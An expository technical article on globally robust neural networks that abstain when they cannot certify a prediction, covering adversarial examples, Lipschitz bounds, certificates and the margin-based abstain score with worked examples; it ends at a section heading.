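# Globally robust neural networks that abstain when they cannot certify an answer

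## Adversarial examples, certificates and Lipschitz bounds

A globally robust neural network, or GloRo Net, is an image classifier that either names a class and guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image would change that class, or gives no answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) introduced the design in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. They added one output, written ⊥, to an ordinary classifier, and the network gives no answer whenever ⊥ has the highest score. The guarantee depends on an upper limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the image changes.

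### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An image reaches a classifier as a list of n numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one. From these the network computes m scores, one for each class, which the field calls logits. Write f for the function that computes the scores and F for the class with the highest score:

F(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

where argmax picks the index i whose score is largest. If the scores for an image are 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck", then F(x) is "cat". The winner's lead over the runner-up, here 0.3, is the margin.

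*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a carefully chosen change to an image, too small for a person to notice, could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. The paper called such altered inputs adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently shown the same weakness in support vector machines and neural networks, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Random noise of the same size rarely does any harm, but an attacker can find a damaging change with little computation.

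Many of the defences that followed worked against the attacks their inventors tried and then failed against better ones. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, observed that this had happened so regularly that the burden of proof now lay with the defender. To prove anything, one first has to say what counts as a small change. GloRo Nets use ordinary straight-line distance, the ℓ2 distance, between two images seen as points in n-dimensional space:

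‖x − x′‖₂ = √((x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²)

The ε-ball around an image x contains every image whose distance from x is at most ε, and ε is the radius. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if, for every x′,

‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

Local robustness is a property of one model at one input, so a network may be locally robust at one photograph and not at another. The definition does not use the true label, so a network that classifies every image in the ball around a photograph of a dog as a cat is locally robust at that photograph.

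### What a certificate guarantees

No one can test every image in the ball, and an adversarial example may exist even if an attack fails to find one. A certificate is a proof, computed for a particular input, that the classifier is locally robust at that input. A prediction with such a proof is called certified.

A certification test is sound if it never certifies a prediction that is not robust. It is complete if it refuses to certify only when an adversarial example exists within the radius. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes a sound test as one with no false positives and a complete test as one with no false negatives. When an incomplete test fails to certify an image, the prediction may be fragile, or it may be robust and the test too crude to prove it.

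A complete method must decide exactly whether a network is robust at a point. For networks with ReLU activations (the most common kind, described below), this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the network. Approximation is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. Methods for large networks, including GloRo Nets, therefore give up completeness but keep soundness.

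Their certificates are also deterministic, so the proof holds without any allowance for chance. The main alternative, randomized smoothing, gives probabilistic ones. It starts from any classifier and builds a new one, the smoothed classifier, whose answer at x is the class that the original would most often return if one added random Gaussian noise to x. The smoothed classifier is provably stable within a radius of

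(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them by classifying many noisy copies of the image, and the estimate can be wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that their prediction procedure either abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's true answer, except with a probability of at most α, which the user chooses. "Abstain" there means that the vote among the noisy copies was too close to call.

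Leino and colleagues note that evaluations of smoothing typically accept an error rate of about 0.1%, which allows around ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images. Smoothing can also use as many as 100,000 noisy copies per image. They found that it took more than ten hours to certify the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while a GloRo Net took under half a second. However, smoothing works with any classifier and usually certifies more images.

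### Lipschitz constants and the product bound

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

Loosely, L limits a function's slope, so if the input moves by ε, the output moves by at most Lε. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is also a valid Lipschitz bound. The function 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3, while x² has no Lipschitz constant over the whole number line because it keeps getting steeper. A bound is global if it holds for all pairs of inputs and local if it holds only near one input.

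Such a bound turns a margin into a certificate. If the score vector moves by at most Lε, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2·Lε, so a margin above √2·Lε cannot vanish inside the ball. With L = 1 and ε = 0.141, a margin of about 0.2 is enough. Without a known L, even a large margin does not certify the answer. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56, a widely used image network, around one CIFAR-10 photograph, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network built to have L = 1, the margin declined slowly, and the certified radius at the same image was about 0.24.

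To find L for a whole network, one starts with its layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. The vector b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so only W affects the layer's bound. The largest factor by which W can stretch a vector is its spectral norm, ‖W‖, which equals its largest singular value. For matrices of realistic size, programs estimate this norm by repeated multiplication, a method called power iteration.

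Stretching factors multiply when layers follow one another. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If g has constant L_g and h has constant L_h, then

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_h · ‖x − x′‖.

Applying the step once for each layer shows that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. This result is called the product bound.

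Suppose a network has two inputs and two linear layers. The first layer doubles the first number and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 2. The second layer triples the first number and leaves the second alone, so its norm is 3. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 6, and it is exact, because moving the first input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.6. If the second layer instead triples the second number and leaves the first alone, its norm is still 3 and the product bound is still 6, but the true constant is 3. A change of 0.1 in the first input grows to 0.2, a change of 0.1 in the second grows to 0.3, and no combined change of size 0.1 grows to more than 0.3. The product bound is loose here because the first layer stretches its input most in one direction and the second layer stretches most in another.

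Activation functions between the linear layers let a network compute more than a single linear map. The usual one, ReLU, replaces each negative number with zero. It never moves two numbers further apart. Their distance stays the same if both are positive, becomes zero if both are negative, and shrinks if their signs differ. Since this holds for every coordinate, ReLU never increases the ℓ2 distance between two vectors either, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the Lipschitz bound.

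MinMax takes the numbers in pairs and puts the larger one first. If two inputs have their pairs in the same order, MinMax rearranges both in the same way and the distance between them stays the same, but if the orders differ, sorting brings the inputs closer. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are √8 apart, and MinMax maps both to (3, 1). Since the distance never grows, the factor is again 1.

The product bound can be tighter with MinMax than with ReLU. Consider the function |x|, whose slope never exceeds 1. A ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two layers of spectral norm √2 each, so the product bound is 2, twice the true value. With MinMax, the first layer can map x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have norm 1, so the bound is exact. Huster and colleagues proved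 that if one measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product bound below 2, and the bound is even looser for functions with more bends. Leino and colleagues found that their networks performed substantially better with MinMax than with ReLU.

The product becomes enormous for deep networks trained without regard to the bound. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. These multiply to about 790,000, so certifying a prediction at a radius of 0.1 would take a margin of more than 110,000. They noted that although a small bound rules out adversarial examples, a large one does not show that they exist. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also notes that a global bound can grow exponentially with depth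 while the network's actual slope near a given input stays far smaller.

### Measures, datasets and radii

Three numbers describe a certified classifier's performance on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the underlying model classifies correctly, ignoring certification. Verified-robust accuracy, or VRA, is the share that the model classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. The rejection rate is the share on which the network outputs ⊥, whether or not the underlying model classified them correctly.

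The GloRo Net that Leino and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 77.0% and a verified-robust accuracy (VRA) of 58.4%. The difference, 18.6% of images, is the share on which the model was right but could not prove its answer stable, so it output ⊥. The total rejection rate is between 18.6% and 41.6%, depending on how many of the wrong answers were certified. Under projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for a harmful change in many small steps, the same model stayed correct on 69.2% of images. The share on which it is both correct and robust therefore lies between 58.4% and 69.2%.

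Most of the experiments use five public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other four contain colour photographs of animals and objects. The table gives the radius that researchers usually certify on each, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much each value would change if the radius were spread evenly over the image, in steps of 1/255, the usual precision of image files.

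| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Usual ℓ2 radius | Even change per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.3 or 1.58 | 2.7 or 14.4 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 36/255 | 0.65 steps |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 36/255 | 0.65 steps |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 36/255 | 0.32 steps |
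| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 36/255 | 0.09 steps |

A change of 36/255, about 0.141, is very small. An attacker could move one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255, or spread the change across the image so that no value moves by a whole step. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, more than thirty times as far.

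The ℓ2 radii of 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10 come from Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018). *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* certified networks against changes to each coordinate of at most 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, then used ℓ2 balls of roughly the same volume. To get the ℓ2 radius, it multiplied the per-coordinate limit by √(d/π), where d is the number of dimensions. For MNIST, d = 784 gives 1.58. For CIFAR-10, 36/255 follows if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in an image; using all 3,072 colour values would have given about 63/255. Later work kept the smaller figure, so the standard radius is a convention for comparing methods, not an estimate of what people can see or attackers can do.

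Leino and colleagues wanted to reduce the computing demands of certification. Most methods for checking a trained network at each input took several orders of magnitude longer than the prediction, and on moderately large networks they timed out or ran out of memory. A global Lipschitz bound needs little computation, since one computes it once and reuses it for every input, but on ordinarily trained networks it was too large to certify anything at a useful radius.

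## Global robustness: keeping the classes apart with a region of no answer

Local robustness concerns one input at a time, but a deployed classifier receives images that nobody has checked in advance. Requiring local robustness at every input does not solve this, because no classifier that uses more than one class can achieve it.

### Why local robustness fails somewhere

Suppose a classifier F labels input a "cat" and input b "dog", and we mark points along the straight line from a to b, including both ends, so that neighbouring points are at most ε apart. Because the labels at the two ends differ, some pair of neighbouring points must have different labels. F is therefore not ε-locally robust at either point in that pair. The same argument works for any ε > 0, since a smaller ε only requires more points.

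Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, proved the result for all non-constant classifiers on real-valued inputs. Their example is a classifier trained with a standard software package on five points on the number line: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. It classifies all five training points correctly, but it is not robust at any radius at the switching point, and at 0.7 it is robust only for radii below about 0.0054.

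The problem remains even though image files store colour values in whole steps of 1/255. Changing one colour value by one step at a time can turn any image into any other. If the two images have different classes, at least one of those steps changes the class. The requirement therefore fails at every radius of 1/255 or more, and the usual radius is 36/255.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument rules out a classifier that always outputs a class and can certify every answer. They also concluded that certifying robustness is futile, and that every finding of robustness in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verifiers, is wrong. Those conclusions go too far, because the failure at 0.6946 does not affect a certificate for 0.4.

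### Agree, or give no answer

Leino and colleagues kept the condition on all pairs of inputs and loosened what counts as agreement. Let G be a classifier whose output is either one of the classes or ⊥. For two outputs c₁ and c₂, write

c₁ ~ c₂ if c₁ = c₂, or c₁ = ⊥, or c₂ = ⊥.

Then G is ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε implies G(x₁) ~ G(x₂).

Geometrically, any two regions in which G names different classes lie more than ε apart, and G outputs ⊥ in the gap between them.

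The relation ~ is not transitive, because cat ~ ⊥ and ⊥ ~ dog, but cat and dog do not agree. Mathematicians call this kind of relation a tolerance relation, and use it for things that look alike at close range although many small steps add up to a visible difference. The lack of transitivity makes the definition satisfiable. If the definition required ordinary equality, neighboring points on the line from a to b would need the same class, so a and b would too. With ~, a and b can have different classes if the model outputs ⊥ between them.

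A path of small steps can lead from cat through ⊥ to dog without violating the definition. If no step is longer than ε, at least one point on the path must receive ⊥, because otherwise every point would have the same class. The guarantee covers only changes within ε of one starting image, so an attacker who repeatedly alters an image by ε can eventually reach another class. However, a system that classified every intermediate version would return ⊥ at least once.

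For ε = 0.1, we can add an abstaining band to the threshold classifier above by outputting ⊥ for every input from 0.6446 to 0.7446, which is 0.05 on each side of the threshold.

| Input | Learned classifier | Classifier with the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | class 0 | class 0 |
| 0.68 | class 0 | ⊥ |
| 0.70 | class 1 | ⊥ |
| 0.80 | class 1 | class 1 |

The inputs 0.68 and 0.70 are only 0.02 apart and had different classes, and now neither gets an answer. Going from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.80, in steps of 0.1, the output changes from class 0 to ⊥ to class 1. A drawback of the band is that it leaves 0.70 without an answer, although 0.70 is a training point that the learned classifier had right.

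### The midpoint argument

In one dimension, a band that extends ε/2 on each side of the threshold is enough. The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let F be any classifier, and let G be a wrapper that outputs either F(x) or ⊥ at each input x. If G outputs F(x) only when F is ε/2-locally robust at x, then G is ε-globally robust.

To prove it, take any x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε. If G outputs ⊥ at either of them, the outputs agree by definition. Otherwise, let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 be the midpoint. Its distance from each of the two inputs is

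‖x₁ − m‖ = ‖x₂ − m‖ = ‖x₁ − x₂‖/2 ≤ ε/2.

F is ε/2-locally robust at both x₁ and x₂, so F(x₁) = F(m) = F(x₂). G therefore gives the same class at both inputs.

The proof works with any sound test for local robustness. If the test is incomplete, G outputs ⊥ more often than necessary, but an extra ⊥ can never violate the definition. Leino and colleagues proved the theorem for GloRo Nets, which use Lipschitz bounds as the test. They noted that, in operation, abstaining is equivalent to adding a routine that returns a model's prediction only after certifying it at radius ε/2. In *Beyond Robustness* (2021), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues described such a wrapper for arbitrary classifiers. For ensembles of decision trees, they showed how to compute in advance a part of the input space where the prediction is stable. The wrapper returns predictions there and outputs ⊥ everywhere else.

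*Playing it Safe* (2019) had already described a classifier that abstains within a set distance of its decision boundary. Computing an input's exact distance to the boundary is generally infeasible for a neural network, so the method ran an adversarial attack on each input and used the result to decide whether to abstain. This test is unsound because an attack can miss a nearby boundary. The classifier then answers where it should have abstained, which breaks the proof of robustness.

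The proof also requires a midpoint between the two inputs. Suppose the inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, and distance is the number of features that differ. Two inputs at distance 1 have nothing halfway between them. A ball of radius 1/2 contains only its centre, so every classifier passes the test at radius 1/2 and the wrapper never abstains, yet neighbouring inputs can have different classes. In this setting the test must use the full radius. Images with ℓ2 distance avoid this problem because a Lipschitz certificate covers every real-valued point in the ball, even if the midpoint of two stored images falls between two steps of 1/255.

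### What the factor of two means

If a wrapper that tests at radius r outputs a class for an input, the underlying model gives that class everywhere within r of the input, and the wrapper outputs no other class anywhere within 2r. For example, if the wrapper outputs "cat", the underlying model may switch to "dog" at a distance between r and 2r, but the wrapper still outputs either "cat" or ⊥ there.

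If a classifier is ε-locally robust at two points and gives them different classes, the points are more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would have to receive both classes. Researchers who report verified-robust accuracy at 36/255 test local robustness at that full radius, so a GloRo Net built for that test is globally robust at 72/255, about 0.282, and the band where it abstains is correspondingly wide.

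The doubled radius does not mean that abstaining makes the problem easier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a conversion between models that may reject an input and models that may not. Suppose a model with a reject option classifies a clean image correctly and, within ε of it, always either rejects or gives the correct class. A classifier without the option can keep the model's answer where there is one. Where the model rejects, the classifier searches within ε/2 for any input that the model does not reject and uses that input's class. If the altered image is within ε/2 of the clean one, the search always succeeds because the clean image is in range. Everything in range is within ε of the clean image, so any class the search finds is correct and the new classifier is robust at ε/2.

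Tramèr compared this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it can be used to check claims about detection. At the time, the best classifiers for CIFAR-10 withstood changes of up to 4/255 per colour value on about 79% of images. A claim of 90% at 8/255 with a reject option would imply 90% at 4/255 without one, well beyond that record. Tramèr examined 14 published detection methods, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known.

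### Hard cases for the definition

A model that outputs ⊥ for every input is globally robust at every radius. Leino and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that training aims for both robustness and accuracy, so that ideally only inputs unlike any real data receive ⊥. Tramèr's definition excludes the model that always outputs ⊥ by counting a rejected clean image as an error.

A constant classifier, which gives every input the same class, is globally robust without using ⊥. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have the same number of test images, its verified-robust accuracy is 10%, compared with 0% for the model that always abstains. Global robustness therefore does not depend on whether answers are correct.

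The argument about the line from a to b also shows that only constant classifiers satisfy the definition without abstaining. Calzavara and colleagues therefore objected that the definition cannot be used to verify existing models, which have no ⊥ output. They were concerned that a classifier might score 0.7 for robustness on one test set and 0.4 on another from the same distribution. They proposed a measure called resilience, which requires the classifier to be correct and stable at a test point and stable at every point in a surrounding neighbourhood. Resilience addresses their concern for existing models, but its guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the test points, while global robustness covers every input.

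Real data can contain a cat image and a dog image within ε of each other. An ε-globally robust network cannot classify both correctly, so it must abstain on at least one or give both the same class. When the wrapper tests at the full radius ε, the same limit applies to images up to 2ε apart.

On the number line, the closest training points of different classes are 0.4 and 0.7. At ε = 0.3, no globally robust classifier can get both right. At ε = 0.1, the classifier did not have to abstain on 0.7, because a threshold at 0.55 would put the band between 0.50 and 0.60, where there are no training points. Huster and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from any other class, which is more than sixteen times 0.282. The definition therefore forces very few abstentions on such images, and most result from where the network has put its boundaries and how loose its bounds are.

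### Other properties with the same name

Much of the verification literature uses "global robustness" for a property of a network's numerical outputs rather than its classes. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust for one of its outputs if any two inputs in a given region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate produce values at most δ apart. This suits a controller, such as an adaptive cruise control system, whose actions should not change drastically when its surroundings barely change. Izza and Marques-Silva note that it is the wrong condition for a classifier, because a tiny change in the scores can change the class. A global Lipschitz bound L implies a version of this property, with δ = Lε, but a statement about classes also requires a margin.

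Other definitions of global robustness cover only confident predictions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define the confidence of a prediction as its margin. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if, for every input it assigns to that class with a confidence of at least δ, no permitted change to the input alters the prediction. These changes can be small alterations to every pixel or visible ones, such as a shift in brightness.

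Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ that works. It encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and tightens upper and lower bounds on δ. In one experiment, the permitted change blackened a 3 × 3 square at the centre of an MNIST digit. Within three hours, VHAGaR found the exact minimum confidence that guarantees this change cannot turn an image classified as a 2 into a 3. For ℓ2 changes, a Lipschitz bound gives a sufficient δ without a search, since every margin above √2·Lε is safe, but this δ can be much larger than necessary.

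Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, measure confidence as a probability, which they obtain by passing the scores through the softmax function. They distinguish two conditions on inputs x and y within ε of each other:

- Asymmetric: if the confidence at x is above a threshold τ, then x and y have the same class.
- Symmetric: if the confidence at both x and y is above τ, then x and y have the same class.

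Athavale and colleagues introduced the asymmetric condition in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). They added the symmetric condition because some networks failed the asymmetric one even though they seemed safe in practice, where a person might review any prediction with low confidence. The symmetric condition is the 2021 definition in another form. Once every prediction with confidence at most τ is replaced with ⊥, it requires that the outputs agree or that at least one is ⊥.

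Their one-dimensional example shows how the two conditions differ. The class scores for input x are x and 0, so the class changes at x = 0, and the confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from zero. The two confident regions are about 2.20 apart, so the symmetric condition holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric one fails because the model confidently assigns x = 1.1 to one class but assigns x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, to the other. The asymmetric condition holds only up to ε = ln 3, half the limit for the symmetric one, matching the factor of two from the midpoint argument.

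All these definitions compare two runs of the network, so verification researchers call them hyperproperties. Checking them on a trained network takes a lot of computation. Athavale and colleagues report that the previous verifier for confidence-based robustness could handle 15 ReLU neurons, and that theirs handles a network with 500 ReLUs or one with six layers of 50. A GloRo Net does not need this check, because the way it computes ⊥ already guarantees global robustness.

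## How the abstain score is computed and why it certifies

The ⊥ output of a GloRo Net has no weights of its own. Its score is calculated from the ordinary class scores and how much any losing class could gain on the winner if the image changed by at most ε. If the winner's score is higher than the ⊥ score, no other class can overtake it under such a change.

### Bounding each score separately

Write y_i for the score f_i(x), and j for the winning class F(x). Suppose K_i is a Lipschitz bound on the score of class i alone, so that a change of size ε moves that score by at most εK_i. The first formula that Leino and colleagues gave for the abstain score is

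y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + ε(K_i + K_j) ].

In the worst case, the winner's score falls by εK_j while a rival's score rises by εK_i. The formula adds both amounts to the rival's score and leaves the winner's score unchanged, so a single comparison of y_j with y_⊥ accounts for both changes. Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that if the GloRo Net outputs anything other than ⊥ at x, its output is F(x), and F is ε-locally robust at x.

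Take a small network with three classes. Its last layer receives two numbers from the layers below, h = (2.0, 1.2), and computes each score as the dot product of h with a weight vector. The weight vectors are w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (−1, 0), so the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and −2.0, and class 1 wins. Suppose that the layers below the last have a Lipschitz bound of 2. Each weight vector has length 1, so K_1, K_2 and K_3 all equal 2. At ε = 0.25, the rival that comes closest is class 2, and

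y_⊥ = 1.2 + 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 2.2.

This is above 2.0, so the network abstains.

The network did not have to abstain here. A change of 0.25 in the image moves h by at most 0.5. The formula allows for the first score falling by 0.5 while the second rises by 0.5, which would take h from (2.0, 1.2) to (1.5, 1.7). Those two points are 0.71 apart, so no permitted change to the image can produce that result.

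### Bounding the margin

The second formula avoids this waste by bounding the difference between two scores directly. The margin Lipschitz bound K_ij is a number such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|(f_j(x) − f_i(x)) − (f_j(x′) − f_i(x′))| ≤ K_ij · ‖x − x′‖.

The abstain score is then

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + εK_ij ].

To calculate K_ij, one uses the fact that the last layer is linear. If h(x) is the vector that reaches the last layer, the margin between classes j and i is (w_j − w_i) · h(x) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when we compare two inputs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. If K_low is the product of the bounds for all layers below the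 last, the margin changes by

|(w_j − w_i) · (h(x) − h(x′))| ≤ ‖w_j − w_i‖ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K_low · ‖x − x′‖.

So K_ij = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K_low. In the example, w_1 − w_2 = (1, −1) has length √2, so the bound for classes 1 and 2 is about 2.83. For classes 1 and 3, w_1 − w_3 = (2, 0) has length 2, so the bound is 4. The table compares the two formulas at ε = 0.25.

| Rival | Score | Sum of the two score bounds | Term in first formula | Margin bound | Term in second formula |
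|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.83 | 1.91 |
| Class 3 | −2.0 | 4 | −1.0 | 4 | −1.0 |

The second formula gives y_⊥ ≈ 1.91. The winner's score of 2.0 is higher, so the network outputs class 1 with a certificate.

The margin bound is never larger than the sum of the two separate bounds, because ‖w_j − w_i‖ ≤ ‖w_j‖ + ‖w_i‖. It equals that sum when the weight vectors point in opposite directions, as they do for classes 1 and 3, where any change that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount. If two classes have identical weight vectors, their margin bound is zero because their scores always change by the same amount.

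The margin bound also improves on the simpler test that requires a lead of √2·Lε, where L is a Lipschitz bound for the whole score vector. The example's last layer has a spectral norm of √2, so L = 2√2 and the required lead at ε = 0.25 is 1.0. Class 1 leads by 0.8, so the simpler test does not certify it. The margin bound is always at least as tight as the simpler test, because ‖w_j − w_i‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer.

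Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama had already proved both tests in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), the second with the same product of ‖w_j − w_i‖ and a bound on the lower layers. They stated the tests for the margin of the true class, which is unknown once a network is deployed. Leino and colleagues (2021) used the predicted class, so the calculation works on an unlabelled image and can be part of the network.

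### The proof

Theorem 4 of the 2021 paper extends the guarantee of Theorem 1 to the tighter formula. Suppose the GloRo Net does not output ⊥ at x, and let j = F(x).

1. The output is j. Every losing class i has y_i ≤ y_i + εK_ij ≤ y_⊥, so no losing class can have a score above y_⊥. Since ⊥ did not win, y_j must be above y_⊥.
2. Take any x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, and any rival class i. By the definition of K_ij, the margin between j and i differs between x and x′ by at most εK_ij.
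3. The margin at x′ is therefore at least (y_j − y_i) − εK_ij, which equals y_j − (y_i + εK_ij). Since y_i + εK_ij ≤ y_⊥, this is at least y_j − y_⊥, which is positive by step 1.
4. So f_j(x′) > f_i(x′) for every rival i, and F(x′) = j.

Since x′ was any point in the ball, F is ε-locally robust at x. Theorem 1 follows as a special case, because K_i + K_j is also a valid, though looser, bound on the margin.

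By step 3, the gap between the winner and ⊥ is also a lower bound on class j's lead anywhere in the ball. In the example, the lead starts at 0.8 and can shrink by at most 0.25 × 2.83 ≈ 0.71, so at least 0.09 remains, which matches the gap of 2.0 − 1.91 = 0.09.

The proof holds regardless of how the network was trained, what the true label is, or whether x resembles the training images. Even a GloRo Net built around an untrained classifier satisfies the theorem, although its answers would be useless. The proof does require K_ij to be a true upper bound. If the computed value is too small, step 2 fails and the certificate proves nothing.

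By the midpoint argument, a network that passes this test at ε never assigns different classes to inputs within 2ε of each other. The example network at ε = 0.25 is therefore globally robust at 0.5.

### The margin test and the certified radius

The winner beats ⊥ exactly when y_j > y_i + εK_ij for every rival i, which is the same as

y_j − y_i > εK_ij for every i ≠ j.

After training, the extra output is a way to express a comparison between each margin and the amount by which that margin could shrink. Murray (2026) states the GloRo check in this form, without mentioning ⊥, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Tobler and colleagues removed the ⊥ output from their trained networks. They wrote a separate routine that loops over the losing classes and stops without certifying as soon as it finds a margin that is too small. They proved the routine correct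 in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Dividing each margin by its bound gives the certified radius at x:

r(x) = min over i ≠ j of (y_j − y_i) / K_ij.

The network names a class exactly when r(x) > ε. In the example, the radius is 0.8/2.83 ≈ 0.28 against class 2 and 4.0/4 = 1.0 against class 3, so the certified radius is the smaller value, 0.28. The first formula would give 0.8/4 = 0.2.

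The geometry of h gives the same figure. Classes 1 and 2 tie where the two numbers in h are equal, and the nearest such point to (2.0, 1.2) is (1.6, 1.6), at a distance of 0.57. The lower layers at most double the size of any change to the image, so the image must change by at least 0.28 to reach that point.

The radius ε does not appear in r(x), so running the network once on an image determines its answer for every ε. This network predicts class 1 at ε = 0.2 and abstains at ε = 0.3.

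A class ranked below second can determine the radius. Suppose we add 3.1 to the third score in the example, raising it to 1.1. Class 3 still has the lowest score, but the winner's margin over it, 0.9, can shrink at a rate of up to 4. The radius against class 3 is therefore 0.225, smaller than the 0.28 for class 2, and at ε = 0.25 the network would now abstain because of class 3. This is why the formula takes the maximum over all the losing classes.

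A class's lead can grow without increasing the radius. If we multiply every weight in the last layer by ten, class 1 leads class 2 by 8.0 instead of 0.8, but the margin bound also grows tenfold, so the radius stays at 0.28. A network becomes easier to certify only if its margins grow relative to its Lipschitz bounds.

### What the extra output adds

One reason to build the test into the network, even though a separate routine can do the same job, is convenience. The network has one output per class plus one for ⊥, and taking the highest score as usual gives either a certified class or ⊥. For each image, this adds one multiplication and one addition per losing class, followed by a maximum.

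The slow part is computing K_ij, which a program does once, after training. For 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs, but their K_ij values all come from a single value of K_low and the distances between 1,000 weight vectors. Tobler and colleagues' program, which uses exact fractions to rule out rounding errors, took 19 hours to compute the bounds for one CIFAR-10 network, and then about 8 milliseconds to certify each output, including the time to read and print the numbers.

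The theorems also hold if K_ij is a local bound for the ball around x, but a program must then recompute the bounds for each image and store a separate set for every image in a batch. The GloRo Net that certified the CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second used 1.8 megabytes per image. On a network of the same design, Leino and colleagues found that a method based on local Lipschitz bounds took 5.8 seconds and 19.1 megabytes, and the earlier method of Wong and colleagues took 2,516 seconds and 1,438 megabytes.

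The more important gain is in training. A routine that returns only "certified" or "not certified" doesn't show a training algorithm which way to adjust the weights, whereas the abstain score changes gradually as the weights change. In the example, y_⊥ contains the term 0.25 × √2 × K_low, so reducing K_low from 2 to 1.9 lowers y_⊥ by about 0.035. An optimiser can calculate such effects for every weight in the network and adjust the weights to raise the winner's score and lower the abstain score together. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) points out that this requires the calculation of the Lipschitz bound to be differentiable.

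Tsuzuku and colleagues had already trained with a differentiable bound, adding the required margin to the score of every wrong class. This step needs the correct label, so it can't be used after training. A GloRo Net uses the same abstain score during training and afterward.

### Ties

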